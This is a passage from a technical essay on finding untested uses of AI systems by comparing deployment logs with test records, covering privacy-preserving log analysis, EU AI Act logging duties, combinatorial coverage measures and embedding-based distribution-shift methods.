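All these calculations treat conversations as independent, but conversations from one customer usually aren't. Suppose 900 conversations fall in an untested cell and one company's automated script produced 870 of them. If the script has a fault, the same fault may appear 870 times, and if the company cancels its contract, nearly all the use in that cell disappears. The 870 conversations still count towards the volume of untested use, but they are closer to one observation as evidence about how customers in general use the system.

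Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of conversations, *m* is the number per customer and *ρ* is the correlation between two conversations from the same customer. If 100 customers contribute 100 conversations each and *ρ* is 0.5, the 10,000 conversations carry about as much information as 198 independent ones. A simple precaution is to report the number of distinct customers next to every count. Even that can mislead, because one person may control many accounts. Clio once found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together.

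### Analysing logs without reading them

Someone or something has to process the text to label it, and people put private information into chatbots. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated check found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person or a small group. Clio gives Anthropic's staff descriptions of groups of conversations, so that most of them never see the conversations themselves. It works in five steps:

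1. A model summarises each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster. It sees 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it.
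5. Another check removes descriptions that contain private information.

The share with identifying details fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and the automated check found none in the final descriptions.

To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlapping categories. The evasiveness probably also made the test conversations worse. The languages were equally common in these sets, unlike in real traffic. In a real log, a rare topic would also receive conversations misassigned from much larger topics, so accuracy is probably below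 94% for the small cells that matter most here.

Clio's minimum cluster size hides rare conditions by design. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one too small to keep. With that cut-off, Clio would discard a condition that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, even if it formed its own cluster, because it would appear only about 10 times in a sample of a million.

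A small set of unusual conversations would usually not form its own cluster, because the clustering method assigns every conversation to some group. If 10 unusual conversations land in a cluster of 1,000, there is a 60% chance that the 50 summaries randomly chosen to describe the cluster include none of them. The description will then cover only the other 990. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

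Stronger privacy protections make rare conditions harder to find. *Urania* (2025) calls Clio's protections heuristic because they depend on how the language model behaves, and proposes a system with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one contribution can change the published result. This limit gives users a firmer guarantee, but it also means the result cannot reliably reveal a condition that occurs in only one conversation.

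Developers looking for untested conditions can avoid part of this problem because they need counts more than descriptions. Software in a restricted environment can label every conversation, count the conversations in each cell, and release a separate count for each large cell and one combined total for the small cells. The total shows how much use falls in rare conditions without describing any of it. To identify those conditions, a few authorised people would need closer access. Anthropic allows this for safety investigations, where it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of staff trace results back to accounts.

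### Uses that leave no usable log

The labels cover only the conversations that the developers can analyse. The published results of Tamkin and colleagues exclude all of Anthropic's business customers, including those who connect their own programs to Claude through the API. Even the safety investigations leave out some accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero-data-retention agreements. Business customers may well use longer inputs and more tools than the general public, so conclusions from consumer conversations may not apply to them.

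Users may also be able to opt out of having their conversations analysed, and those who do may discuss more sensitive subjects. A log may keep an attachment's file name but not its contents, so a one-line request with a 300-page contract attached would look like a short conversation. Such a row should have "unknown" in the length column.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, leave the largest gap. When a hospital runs Gemma 4 on its own computers, Google DeepMind receives no log. The hospital can compare its use with its own tests and whatever Google DeepMind has published, but nobody has logs covering all the model's users.

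If developers know roughly how many conversations are missing from a log, they can calculate a range for the share that involves untested conditions. Suppose billing records show that the log covers 80% of conversations, and 3% of the logged conversations involve untested conditions. The share for all conversations is then at least 2.4%, if none of the missing conversations involve untested conditions, and at most 22.4%, if all of them do. Reporting only the 3% would assume that the missing users behave like the rest.

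Researchers outside the company usually have no access to its logs and must use public data. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a set of a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share their chats. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were only a greeting. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat also contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, which were not among the main uses of Claude. Anyone who uses WildChat in place of a current system's log will therefore see few long conversations and very little work by agents. OpenAI's comparison data had a similar but smaller limitation because they came from ChatGPT and not from Codex, its coding agent.

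### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the uses listed in Annex III, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. An ordinary customer-service chatbot would often be in neither group.

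The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
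| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |

Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after release. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could plausibly meet the requirement with a log that omits the language used or the tools available, but such a log would be of little use for comparison with tests.

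The division of duties can also leave the test record and the log with different organizations. For example, a provider that sells software for screening job applicants has the tests, while the employer that uses it may have the only log. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a provider that wants to make the comparison should write access to logs, or at least to counts by condition, into its contracts.

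Under the original Act, these duties would have applied from August 2026 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

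Article 72's status is less clear. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, therefore lists Article 72 as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, a year earlier than originally planned. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with Chapter III requirements that do not apply yet, so it is hard to say what providers would have to check in the meantime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template.

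## Counting the combinations that were used but never tested

Once the test record and the log have the same columns, developers can find untested use by counting. The hypothetical support assistant had tests in 8 of its 27 cells. Suppose its log contains 100,000 conversations, which fall in 12 cells:

| Language and length | No tools | Read-only | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 52,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
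| English, medium | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| English, long | 0 | 0 | 800 (untested) |
| Spanish, short | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 (untested) |
| Spanish, medium | 0 | 1,200 (untested) | 0 |
| Other, short | 500 (untested) | 0 | 0 |

The log has no long Spanish conversations, and no medium or long ones in other languages.

The four untested cells hold 3,000 conversations, so the untested share is 3% if one test is enough for a cell to count as tested. If a cell needs at least 59 tests, the share is 4%, because the cell for short Spanish conversations with read-only tools has only 5. Both figures describe only this log and have no confidence limits.

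The gaps are easy to see in the table when there are three factors, but with 20, almost every conversation would be the only one in its cell. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, avoids this by looking at only a few factors at a time.

### Single values, pairs and triples

A *t-way combination* consists of one value for each of *t* factors. A short Spanish conversation with write access contains three single values, three pairs (such as Spanish with write access) and one triple.

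*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all possible t-way combinations that appear in a dataset. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) illustrates it with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. The three factors are whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. These factors have 12 possible pairs of values, and 10 of them appear among the four animals, so the 2-way coverage is 83%. The missing pairs are hair without live birth and ocean without live birth.

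*Set difference combinatorial coverage* compares two datasets with each other. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced it for machine-learning data. If *L*ₜ is the set of t-way combinations in the logs and *T*ₜ is the set in the tests, it is

*SDCC*ₜ = |*L*ₜ ∖ *T*ₜ| / |*L*ₜ|

This is the one-way difference that Wang, Brun and Orso calculated for statements and method calls, applied to combinations of factor values. A higher value means a larger gap, despite the word "coverage" in its name.

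For the support assistant, the results are:

| *t* | Combinations in the logs | Of these, not in the tests | Set difference | Conversations with at least one untested combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 1,300 (1.3%) |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 3,000 (3%) |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 33% | 3,000 (3%) |

A team that checks each factor separately will find only two untested values, "long" and "other language", which together account for 1,300 conversations. It will miss the other 1,700, more than half of the untested use. These are the 1,200 medium-length Spanish conversations with read-only tools and the 500 short Spanish ones with write access. The tests included Spanish, medium length and write access, but never combined Spanish with either of the other two.

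The last two columns differ so much because the set difference counts each combination once, however many people used it. Developers need the list of combinations to decide what to test, and the share of conversations to see how much use those combinations account for.

### Why the comparison starts from the log

Swapping the two sets in the formula gives the share of tested combinations that nobody used. For the support assistant, this share is 0% for every *t*, because users reached all eight tested cells. It would still be 0% if users had also reached all 19 untested cells, so it cannot measure untested use.

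Comparing the tests with every possible combination creates a different problem by flagging combinations that nobody has used. The assistant's tests cover 14 of 27 possible pairs and 8 of 27 possible triples. Only 6 of the 13 untested pairs occur in the log, so a team that worked through the full list would spend more than half its effort on the other 7.

This problem also contributed to a dispute about coverage in machine learning. Li and others had argued that a high score against the full list of combinations a neural network could receive means little, because most of them never arise naturally. Cody, Lanus and colleagues reply in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) that the set difference avoids this objection because it compares two sets of real data. This seems right for logs, since every combination in them occurred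 at least once.

The disadvantage is that the set difference cannot include an untested combination until someone has used it. If the company starts selling in Portugal, users may have long conversations in Portuguese, a combination that was in neither the tests nor the old log. Before release there is no log, so developers have to use a list of possible combinations instead, perhaps limited to the ones they expect.

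### How many factors to combine

With *k* factors of *v* values each, the number of possible t-way combinations is

C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t*

where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *k* factors. For 20 factors of four values, this gives:

| *t* | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 3,040 |
| 3 | 72,960 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 |
| 6 | 158,760,960 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion |

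Covering these combinations takes far fewer tests than the table suggests, because a single test contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Software testers use *covering arrays*, which are sets of tests that include every t-way combination. Lanus and Freeman explain that the number of tests in a covering array grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

Testing a combination once shows very little about how often the system fails under it. Any two of these factors have 16 pairs of values, and each test covers one of those pairs, so testing every pair 59 times takes at least 944 tests (16 × 59). Testing every triple 59 times takes at least 3,776 tests (64 × 59).

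Evidence from ordinary software suggests *t* can be fairly small. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which interactions among six or fewer factors triggered most failures. Language models may fail differently, and even six would be too many here, because with 20 factors each conversation contains 38,760 six-way combinations. A log of 100,000 conversations could easily contain millions of untested ones, far too many for anyone to examine.

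A team can calculate the share of affected conversations for *t* = 1, 2 and 3. The share can only rise or stay the same as *t* grows, because if the tests lack a pair, they also lack every triple that contains it. For the support assistant, it rises from 1.3% to 3% at pairs and stays there at triples, so pairs are enough to find all the untested use. If the share jumped to 60% at triples, the list of untested triples would probably be too long to act on. The team could then work with pairs and add a few triples that it has a specific reason to worry about, such as the combination of reading web pages, sending email and having access to private files.

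Tests spread evenly over combinations also give a poor estimate of average accuracy. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) trained a model to classify pictures of pedestrians that was about 95.5% accurate by the developer's own measure. When they chose test images evenly across combinations, the measured accuracy differed significantly from that figure. Choosing images according to how common each value was brought the result much closer to it, and modelling how the values depend on one another brought it closer still. Weighting each cell's result by its share of the log should therefore give a better estimate of average performance from evenly spread tests.

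### Bins and impossible combinations

Developers have to divide numeric factors, such as conversation length, into bins before they can count combinations. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose dividing a range until every test within a bin has the same probability of failing. Suppose "medium" means 5 to 20 turns, and the assistant fails 2% of the time at 6 turns but 10% of the time at 18. That bin is too wide, because if all the medium-length tests had 6 turns, the 17,000 medium-length English conversations in the log would count as tested even if most of them had 18.

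Developers rarely know the failure rates in advance, so researchers often use a mechanical rule, such as ranges of equal width or bins that hold equal numbers of examples. Equal widths can work badly for conversation length, because most conversations are short and one very long one can stretch the scale. If the longest has 300 turns, the first of three equal-width bins would include every conversation of up to 100 turns. The tests and the log need the same bin boundaries, and the team should set them before seeing the result, since wider bins usually make the gap look smaller.

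Some combinations can't occur. An assistant with no tools cannot have permission to delete files, so a list of possible combinations should leave out that pair. A list taken from a log rarely needs this correction, because impossible combinations never occur in use. If a seemingly impossible combination does appear in the log, either the labels are wrong or the combination was possible after all. People can easily mistake a possible combination for an impossible one. In the animal example, a platypus has hair and lays eggs, though someone might have assumed that hair never occurs without live birth.

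### Finding the most general gaps

A list of untested combinations often repeats the same gap many times. Nine of the support assistant's 19 untested cells are there because the developers never ran a long conversation. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) presents a way to find the broadest description of each gap.

A *pattern* describes part of a dataset by giving either a value or "any" for each factor. For example, (Spanish, any, write) matches every Spanish conversation with write access, whatever its length. A pattern is *uncovered* if fewer than a chosen number of rows match it. Replacing one of its values with "any" gives a broader pattern, called a parent. A *maximal uncovered pattern* is an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered, so no broader pattern describes the gap.

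Their simplest search starts with the broadest pattern and works down. With a minimum of one test, it goes through the support assistant's tests as follows:

1. It starts with (any, any, any), which matches all 2,000 tests.
2. It fills in one factor, which gives nine patterns. Two of them, (any, long, any) and (other, any, any), match no tests. The search records both and ignores every narrower pattern inside them, because those must be uncovered too.
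3. It fills in a second factor, which leaves 16 patterns outside the recorded gaps. Two of these match no tests: (Spanish, medium, any) and (Spanish, any, write).
4. It fills in the third factor. Only eight cells remain outside the recorded gaps, and all of them have tests, so the search ends.

The 19 untested cells therefore reduce to four patterns. Asudeh and colleagues designed the search for a single dataset, but developers can add the log counts to see which gaps matter most:

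| Gap in the tests | Cells inside the gap | Logged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, medium length | 3 | 1,200 |
| Long conversations | 9 | 800 |
| Languages other than English and Spanish | 9 | 500 |
| Spanish, write access | 3 | 500 |

Some cells belong to more than one gap, but no conversation in this log does, so the last column adds up to 3,000. The most used gap is one of the narrowest.

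The top-down search is slow when most patterns are covered, because it has to pass through all the covered ones. Asudeh and colleagues offer two alternatives. One, suited to datasets with few gaps, starts from the individual cells and adds up their counts to get the counts for broader patterns, stopping wherever it reaches a covered pattern.

The other, called DeepDiver, follows a single path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs back up to find the broadest one. In the example, it might go from (any, any, any) to (Spanish, any, any) to (Spanish, long, any), which has no tests. One of that pattern's parents, (any, long, any), also has none, so DeepDiver moves up to it. Its only parent is (any, any, any), which is covered, so DeepDiver records "long" as a gap. It can then skip the 15 narrower patterns inside that gap.

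No method is fast in every case, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove this by constructing a dataset with 20 rows and 20 yes-or-no factors that has 184,776 of them when a pattern needs at least 11 rows to count as covered. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a minimum of about 30 rows, which may be too few for tests where mistakes have serious consequences.

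They also look for the smallest set of extra rows that would fill the gaps. This works less well for tests when a log is available. A medium-length Spanish conversation with write access would fall in two of the four gaps, and a long conversation in another language would fall in the other two. These two tests would cover all four gaps, but both would be in cells that nobody used. It makes more sense to add tests in the four cells where the log shows real use.

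### Do missing combinations predict errors?

Researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing new data with a model's *training* data rather than its tests. The difference matters because a combination missing from the training data gives the model less to learn from, while one missing from the tests only means that the developers haven't checked it. The experiments are still relevant because tests and training data often come from the same collection and share its gaps. In 2025, Lanus and Freeman still described monitoring after deployment as a proposed use of these methods.

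Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (*ATTL*) used 32,000 small satellite images of California, a quarter of which showed an aeroplane. They trained a model to detect planes in the 21,151 images from Southern California and tested it on the 10,849 from the north. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 92%. When they trained on the northern images and tested on the southern ones, accuracy did not fall, even though the northern set was half as large.

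The set difference matched this pattern. The researchers recorded the average and the variance of six colour properties in each image, with three bins for each, and paired each of these 12 factors with whether the image contained a plane. This gave 72 possible pairs:

| | Pairs present | Missing from the other region |
|---|---|---|
| Northern images | 67 | 8 (12%) |
| Southern images | 60 | 1 (2%) |

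The southern training set therefore lacked 12% of the pairs in the northern images, while the northern set lacked only 2% of those in the southern images. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, say the measure could have predicted the result. That is plausible, but two comparisons from one pair of regions are too few to establish a general rule. The pairs also included the correct answer (plane or no plane), which a deployment log usually lacks.

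Ahamed and colleagues then added northern images to the training set. Adding 395 images that contained missing 4-way combinations raised accuracy on the remaining northern images to 96.5%, compared with 94.9% for 395 random ones. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the researchers removed the added images from the test set. If the targeted images were harder than the random ones, removing them left an easier test.

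A second set of experiments gives more detail and shows where the relation breaks down. Cody and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits, then tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They used four factors: the digit itself, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map of visual similarity produced by another neural network. They compared the pairs of values in both directions:

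| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated images, missing from the upright ones | Pairs in the upright images, missing from the rotated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The third column covers combinations that appear in the logs but not in the tests. It stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%, so here it hardly predicts the overall error rate. The last column covers the reverse, combinations that appear in the tests but not in the logs. It follows accuracy closely, but a log could lose many of these combinations simply because fewer people used the system.

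The forward direction was better at identifying individual images that the model was likely to misclassify. At 45 degrees, the model correctly classified 49% of images whose pairs had all appeared in the upright set, but only 18% of flagged images, which had at least one pair that had not. At 15 degrees the figures were 96% and 81%. But the model also got many unflagged images wrong. At 90 degrees it misclassified 79% of them, and even at 45 degrees they accounted for about three-quarters of all its errors.

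The choice of factors had a large effect. Without the similarity map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because the closed loop and the amount of ink hardly change when a digit is rotated. A chatbot test would have the same problem if it recorded language and length but the failures depended on something else, such as whether the user is angry.

The same experiments show why counting each combination only once can mislead. One model was trained only on digits rotated by 15 degrees, and another on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, their set differences were almost the same, at 7.8% and 7.0%. But 1,337 of the images contained at least one pair missing from the first model's training set, while only 232 contained a pair missing from the second's. The second model was also more accurate on images whose pairs were all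 in its own training set (85%, against 75% for the first model).

Because so much depends on the factors, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried using software to construct them in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*. Metric learning transforms the data so that examples of the same class move closer together and examples of different classes move apart. They applied three such methods to six public datasets of 178 to 3,810 examples, including measurements of wine, rice and tumours. They then trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits of each dataset and measured set differences for combinations of two, three and four features. A useful measure should give different values for examples a classifier gets right and examples it gets wrong.

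For each of the 18 pairings of a dataset with a value of *t*, Cody and Freeman compared the best of the three methods with the original features. The learned features widened the difference in 10 cases, did not change it significantly in 5, and narrowed it in 3, all on the rice data. They conclude that learned features make the measure better at predicting errors, although the results still depend heavily on the dataset.

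This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, for three reasons. First, Cody and Freeman learned the features from all the data, including the correct answers for the test examples, which developers would not have for new use. Second, they chose the best of three methods in each case, which also favours the learned features. Third, they measured the share of training combinations missing from the test examples, and a smaller group will usually lack more combinations whatever it contains. Accurate classifiers make few errors, so their wrongly classified groups are small. Cody and Freeman found that the difference between the groups grew with accuracy, as expected from group size alone, and they describe no correction for group size.

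*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) describes a later experiment that directly tested which factors matter, using satellite images of aircraft. For each combination under study, the researchers trained a new model on a training set without it, then compared the model's performance on test images with and without the combination. They kept the training set size and the other training settings constant.

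Landscape type and hour of day clearly affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found), with p-values below 0.003. Image resolution had weaker effects on both, and season affected only recall, but these results would not remain significant after a strict correction for the ten comparisons. Camera angle had no significant effect on either measure, so including it as a column in the table would have added gaps that made no detectable difference.

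Retraining a large language model for every combination would cost far too much, so its developers have to repeat tests with one factor changed instead. They can then drop the columns that make no difference. This works only for factors they have already thought of, so they also need a way to find unusual inputs that no column describes.

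## Comparing free text and other inputs that resist categories

A customer might write to the support assistant sarcastically, paste in a solicitor's letter, or ask for a refund in verse. The 27-cell table has no columns for these variations, and nobody could list them all in advance. *Embeddings* let developers compare the texts directly. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes from a text. If each list is treated as a point in space, texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. "Where's the parcel?" and "My order hasn't arrived yet" have no words in common, but their points should be near each other and far from that of a question about passwords. Other models compute embeddings for images and recordings, so the methods below apply to those too.

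### The distance to the nearest tests

The simplest method is to measure how far each logged input lies from the tests most like it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) gives a procedure for finding inputs unlike a reference set. With the tests as the reference set, developers can adapt it as follows:

1. Set aside some of the tests, perhaps a fifth.
2. Compute an embedding for every test and logged input, and scale each one to length 1. The distance between any two is then between 0 and 2.
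3. For each held-out test, find the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the remaining tests.
4. Sort these distances and take the one that 95% of the held-out tests do not exceed. This is the threshold.
5. Measure the same distance for each logged input, and flag every input beyond the threshold.

Setting the threshold doesn't require examples of unusual inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets it from the false-alarm rate the user will accept, and a rate of 5% gives the same 95% cut-off.

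Each logged input now has a distance, so developers can read the most distant inputs first. The method flags about 5% of inputs even if they are just like the tests, so the flagged share needs correcting before anyone reports it. If the method flags 8% of the log, the formula for label errors puts the unfamiliar share at (0.08 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 3.2%, assuming the method catches every unfamiliar input. The share is higher if it misses some. In a log of 100,000 conversations, a 5% false alarm rate also leaves developers with thousands of ordinary conversations to read. A rate of 0.1% would leave far fewer, but estimating that threshold takes several thousand held-out tests.

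The choice of *k* affects what counts as tested. When *k* is 1, a single unusual test makes every input within the threshold distance of it count as tested. When *k* is 59, an input counts only if at least 59 tests lie within that distance, which is similar to requiring 59 tests in a cell. But the threshold will also be larger, because a test's 59th neighbour is further away than its first.

The held-out tests also need to be reasonably independent of the others. If developers wrote 40 variants of each question, almost every held-out variant will closely resemble some of the remaining tests. The threshold will then be tiny, and the method will flag nearly all real use. This is a realistic worry because the test prompts in the red-team study described earlier closely resembled one another. Developers can avoid the problem by holding out all variants of a question together.

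A large distance shows only that an input is unfamiliar. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) assessed over 500 models in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* and found that how well a model flags unfamiliar inputs was largely independent of how well it performs on changed data.

### A classifier that separates logs from tests

Developers can also train a classifier to guess whether an input came from the tests or the logs. They take equal numbers of inputs from each, label them by source, train the classifier on some of them, and run it on the rest. The classifier can use embeddings or the text itself.

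The classifier returns an overall accuracy and, for each input, a score that is the estimated probability that the input came from the log. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier cannot distinguish logged inputs from tests. A score of *s* implies that inputs of this kind are *s* / (1 − *s*) times as common in the log as in the tests, so a score of 0.9 means nine times as common. A kind of input with no tests should score close to 1. Developers find the score that only 1% of held-out tests exceed, then read the logged inputs that score higher.

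The main weakness of this method is that the classifier will use any difference that separates test inputs from logged ones, however trivial. If testers start their sentences with capital letters and users often don't, the classifier could be highly accurate even if the tests cover every topic in the log. Developers should look at high-scoring inputs before drawing conclusions from its accuracy, and remove such clues where they can.

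The classifier can miss rare kinds of use. With 2,000 tests and 2,000 logged inputs, a kind of use that makes up 0.1% of traffic contributes about two examples, too few for the classifier to learn from.

### Comparing whole samples

Some measures reduce the comparison to a single number for the two samples. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) starts from a function that gives the similarity of any two embeddings. If *A*ₜₜ is the average similarity between two tests, *A*ₗₗ the average between two logged inputs, and *A*ₜₗ the average between a test and a logged input, then

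MMD² = *A*ₜₜ + *A*ₗₗ − 2*A*ₜₗ

If these averages are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, the squared discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.90 = 0.20. When the two sets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0, apart from sampling error.

*MAUVE* is a newer measure that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 for comparing machine-written text with human writing. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, use it to compare sets of prompts. It works in four steps:

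1. Software groups the embeddings from both sets into clusters.
2. It calculates what share of each set falls in each cluster.
3. It mixes the two sets of shares in many different proportions, and measures how far each set is from each mixture.
4. It plots the results as a curve and calculates the area under it.

The area ranges from 0 to 1, and a lower value means a larger difference, the opposite of MMD.

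For either measure, developers can set a threshold by repeatedly splitting the tests at random into two parts and comparing the parts. If the measure shows a larger difference between logs and tests than in 95% of these splits, chance is unlikely to explain it. The samples should be the same size in both comparisons, because small samples differ a little even when they come from one source. Seegmiller and Preum compared 72 pairs of random samples from the same data and got an average MAUVE of 0.96, where 1 means no difference.

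### Different frequencies and absent conditions

None of these whole-sample measures shows whether the log contains the same kinds of input as the tests in different proportions, or contains something the tests lack. Only the second case involves untested use.

*Total variation distance* makes the problem easy to see. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, use it to compare sets of model responses, but it works equally well for inputs. If *pᵢ* is the share of tests of kind *i* and *qᵢ* is the share of logged inputs of that kind, the distance is

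*D* = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no kind in common.

Suppose hard cases make up 50% of the tests and 1% of traffic, and the rest are easy cases. The distance is ½ × (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.49, even though every kind of use has plenty of tests. Testing hard cases more often than they occur is usually good practice. Suppose instead that 0.1% of traffic is of a kind that nobody tested, and everything else matches. The distance is only ½ × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.001, but a log of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 with no counterpart in the tests.

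| | Hard cases tested more often than they occur | A small group never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Untested share of traffic | 0% | 0.1% |
| Total variation distance | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.28 | 0.0005 |
| Best possible accuracy of a classifier | 74.5% | 50.05% |
| Highest ideal score of any logged input | 0.66 | 1 |

(Jensen–Shannon divergence is another measure that Garcia-Lorite and Merino use. It compares each set with the average of the two, and also runs from 0 to 1.)

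MMD has the same problem. In the second example it equals 0.001 times the discrepancy between the untested group and everything else, so squared MMD is a millionth of the squared discrepancy. The harmless case scores far higher than the one with a gap, so no threshold on such a score could flag the gap without also flagging the harmless case. A low total variation distance does limit the size of the gap, because the untested share can never exceed it. For free text, though, somebody has to group the inputs before calculating the shares, and a group that contains tests can also contain an untested kind of input.

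A divergence score alone therefore cannot show whether people use the system in untested ways. Results for individual inputs give better evidence. In the first example, every logged input has tests nearby, while in the second, the 100 untested conversations should be at the top of a list sorted by distance from the nearest test. The last row of the table shows the same contrast for a perfect classifier, although a real one would need enough examples to learn from.

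Developers can also cluster the tests and logged inputs together, count the tests in each cluster, and list the clusters that have logged inputs but few or no tests. The result resembles the table of cells, except that someone has to read each cluster to find out what it contains. Dividing the data into more clusters tends to raise the untested share, just as adding factors does. As with Clio, a few strange conversations can end up in a much larger cluster, so it makes sense to check distances within clusters too.

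Statistical significance also doesn't show whether a difference between tests and logs is important. If 20.0% of a million tests and 20.2% of a million logged conversations concern billing, the difference is highly significant (*p* ≈ 0.0004) but hardly matters. With only 2,000 tests, the same difference would not be significant, because the smaller sample gives a less precise estimate. Developers choose their tests deliberately, so they already know that tests and logs have different distributions, and with millions of logs and enough tests, a significance test will nearly always confirm this.

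A significance test can also find no difference between the log and the tests when some kinds of use are untested. Suppose developers draw 2,000 tests at random from the log. The two sets then have the same distribution, so a good significance test should usually find no difference. Yet a kind of use that makes up 0.1% of traffic still has a 14% chance of having no test (0.999 to the power 2,000).

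### How much do real prompts shift?

Seegmiller and Preum measured how prompts differ between periods, user groups and regions, and whether these differences affect models. They took 479,000 first messages from WildChat that software had classified as English, together with the responses of the OpenAI models that users were talking to. They then set up 192 comparisons:

- **Time** (64 settings): They sorted the messages by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months, and compared earlier data with a later month.
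- **User group** (56 settings): They divided users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, which gave eight usable groups.
- **Region** (72 settings): They compared nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

They fine-tuned 81 models by training each of three base models on 27 sets of conversations. The base models were Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, all small by current standards. In each setting, they compared a model trained on one set of conversations with an "oracle" version of the same base model, trained on conversations from the same source as the evaluation prompts. Both models answered 100 prompts from that source, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Across 192 settings and three base models, the total was 57,600 prompts.

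| Kind of shift | Average MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

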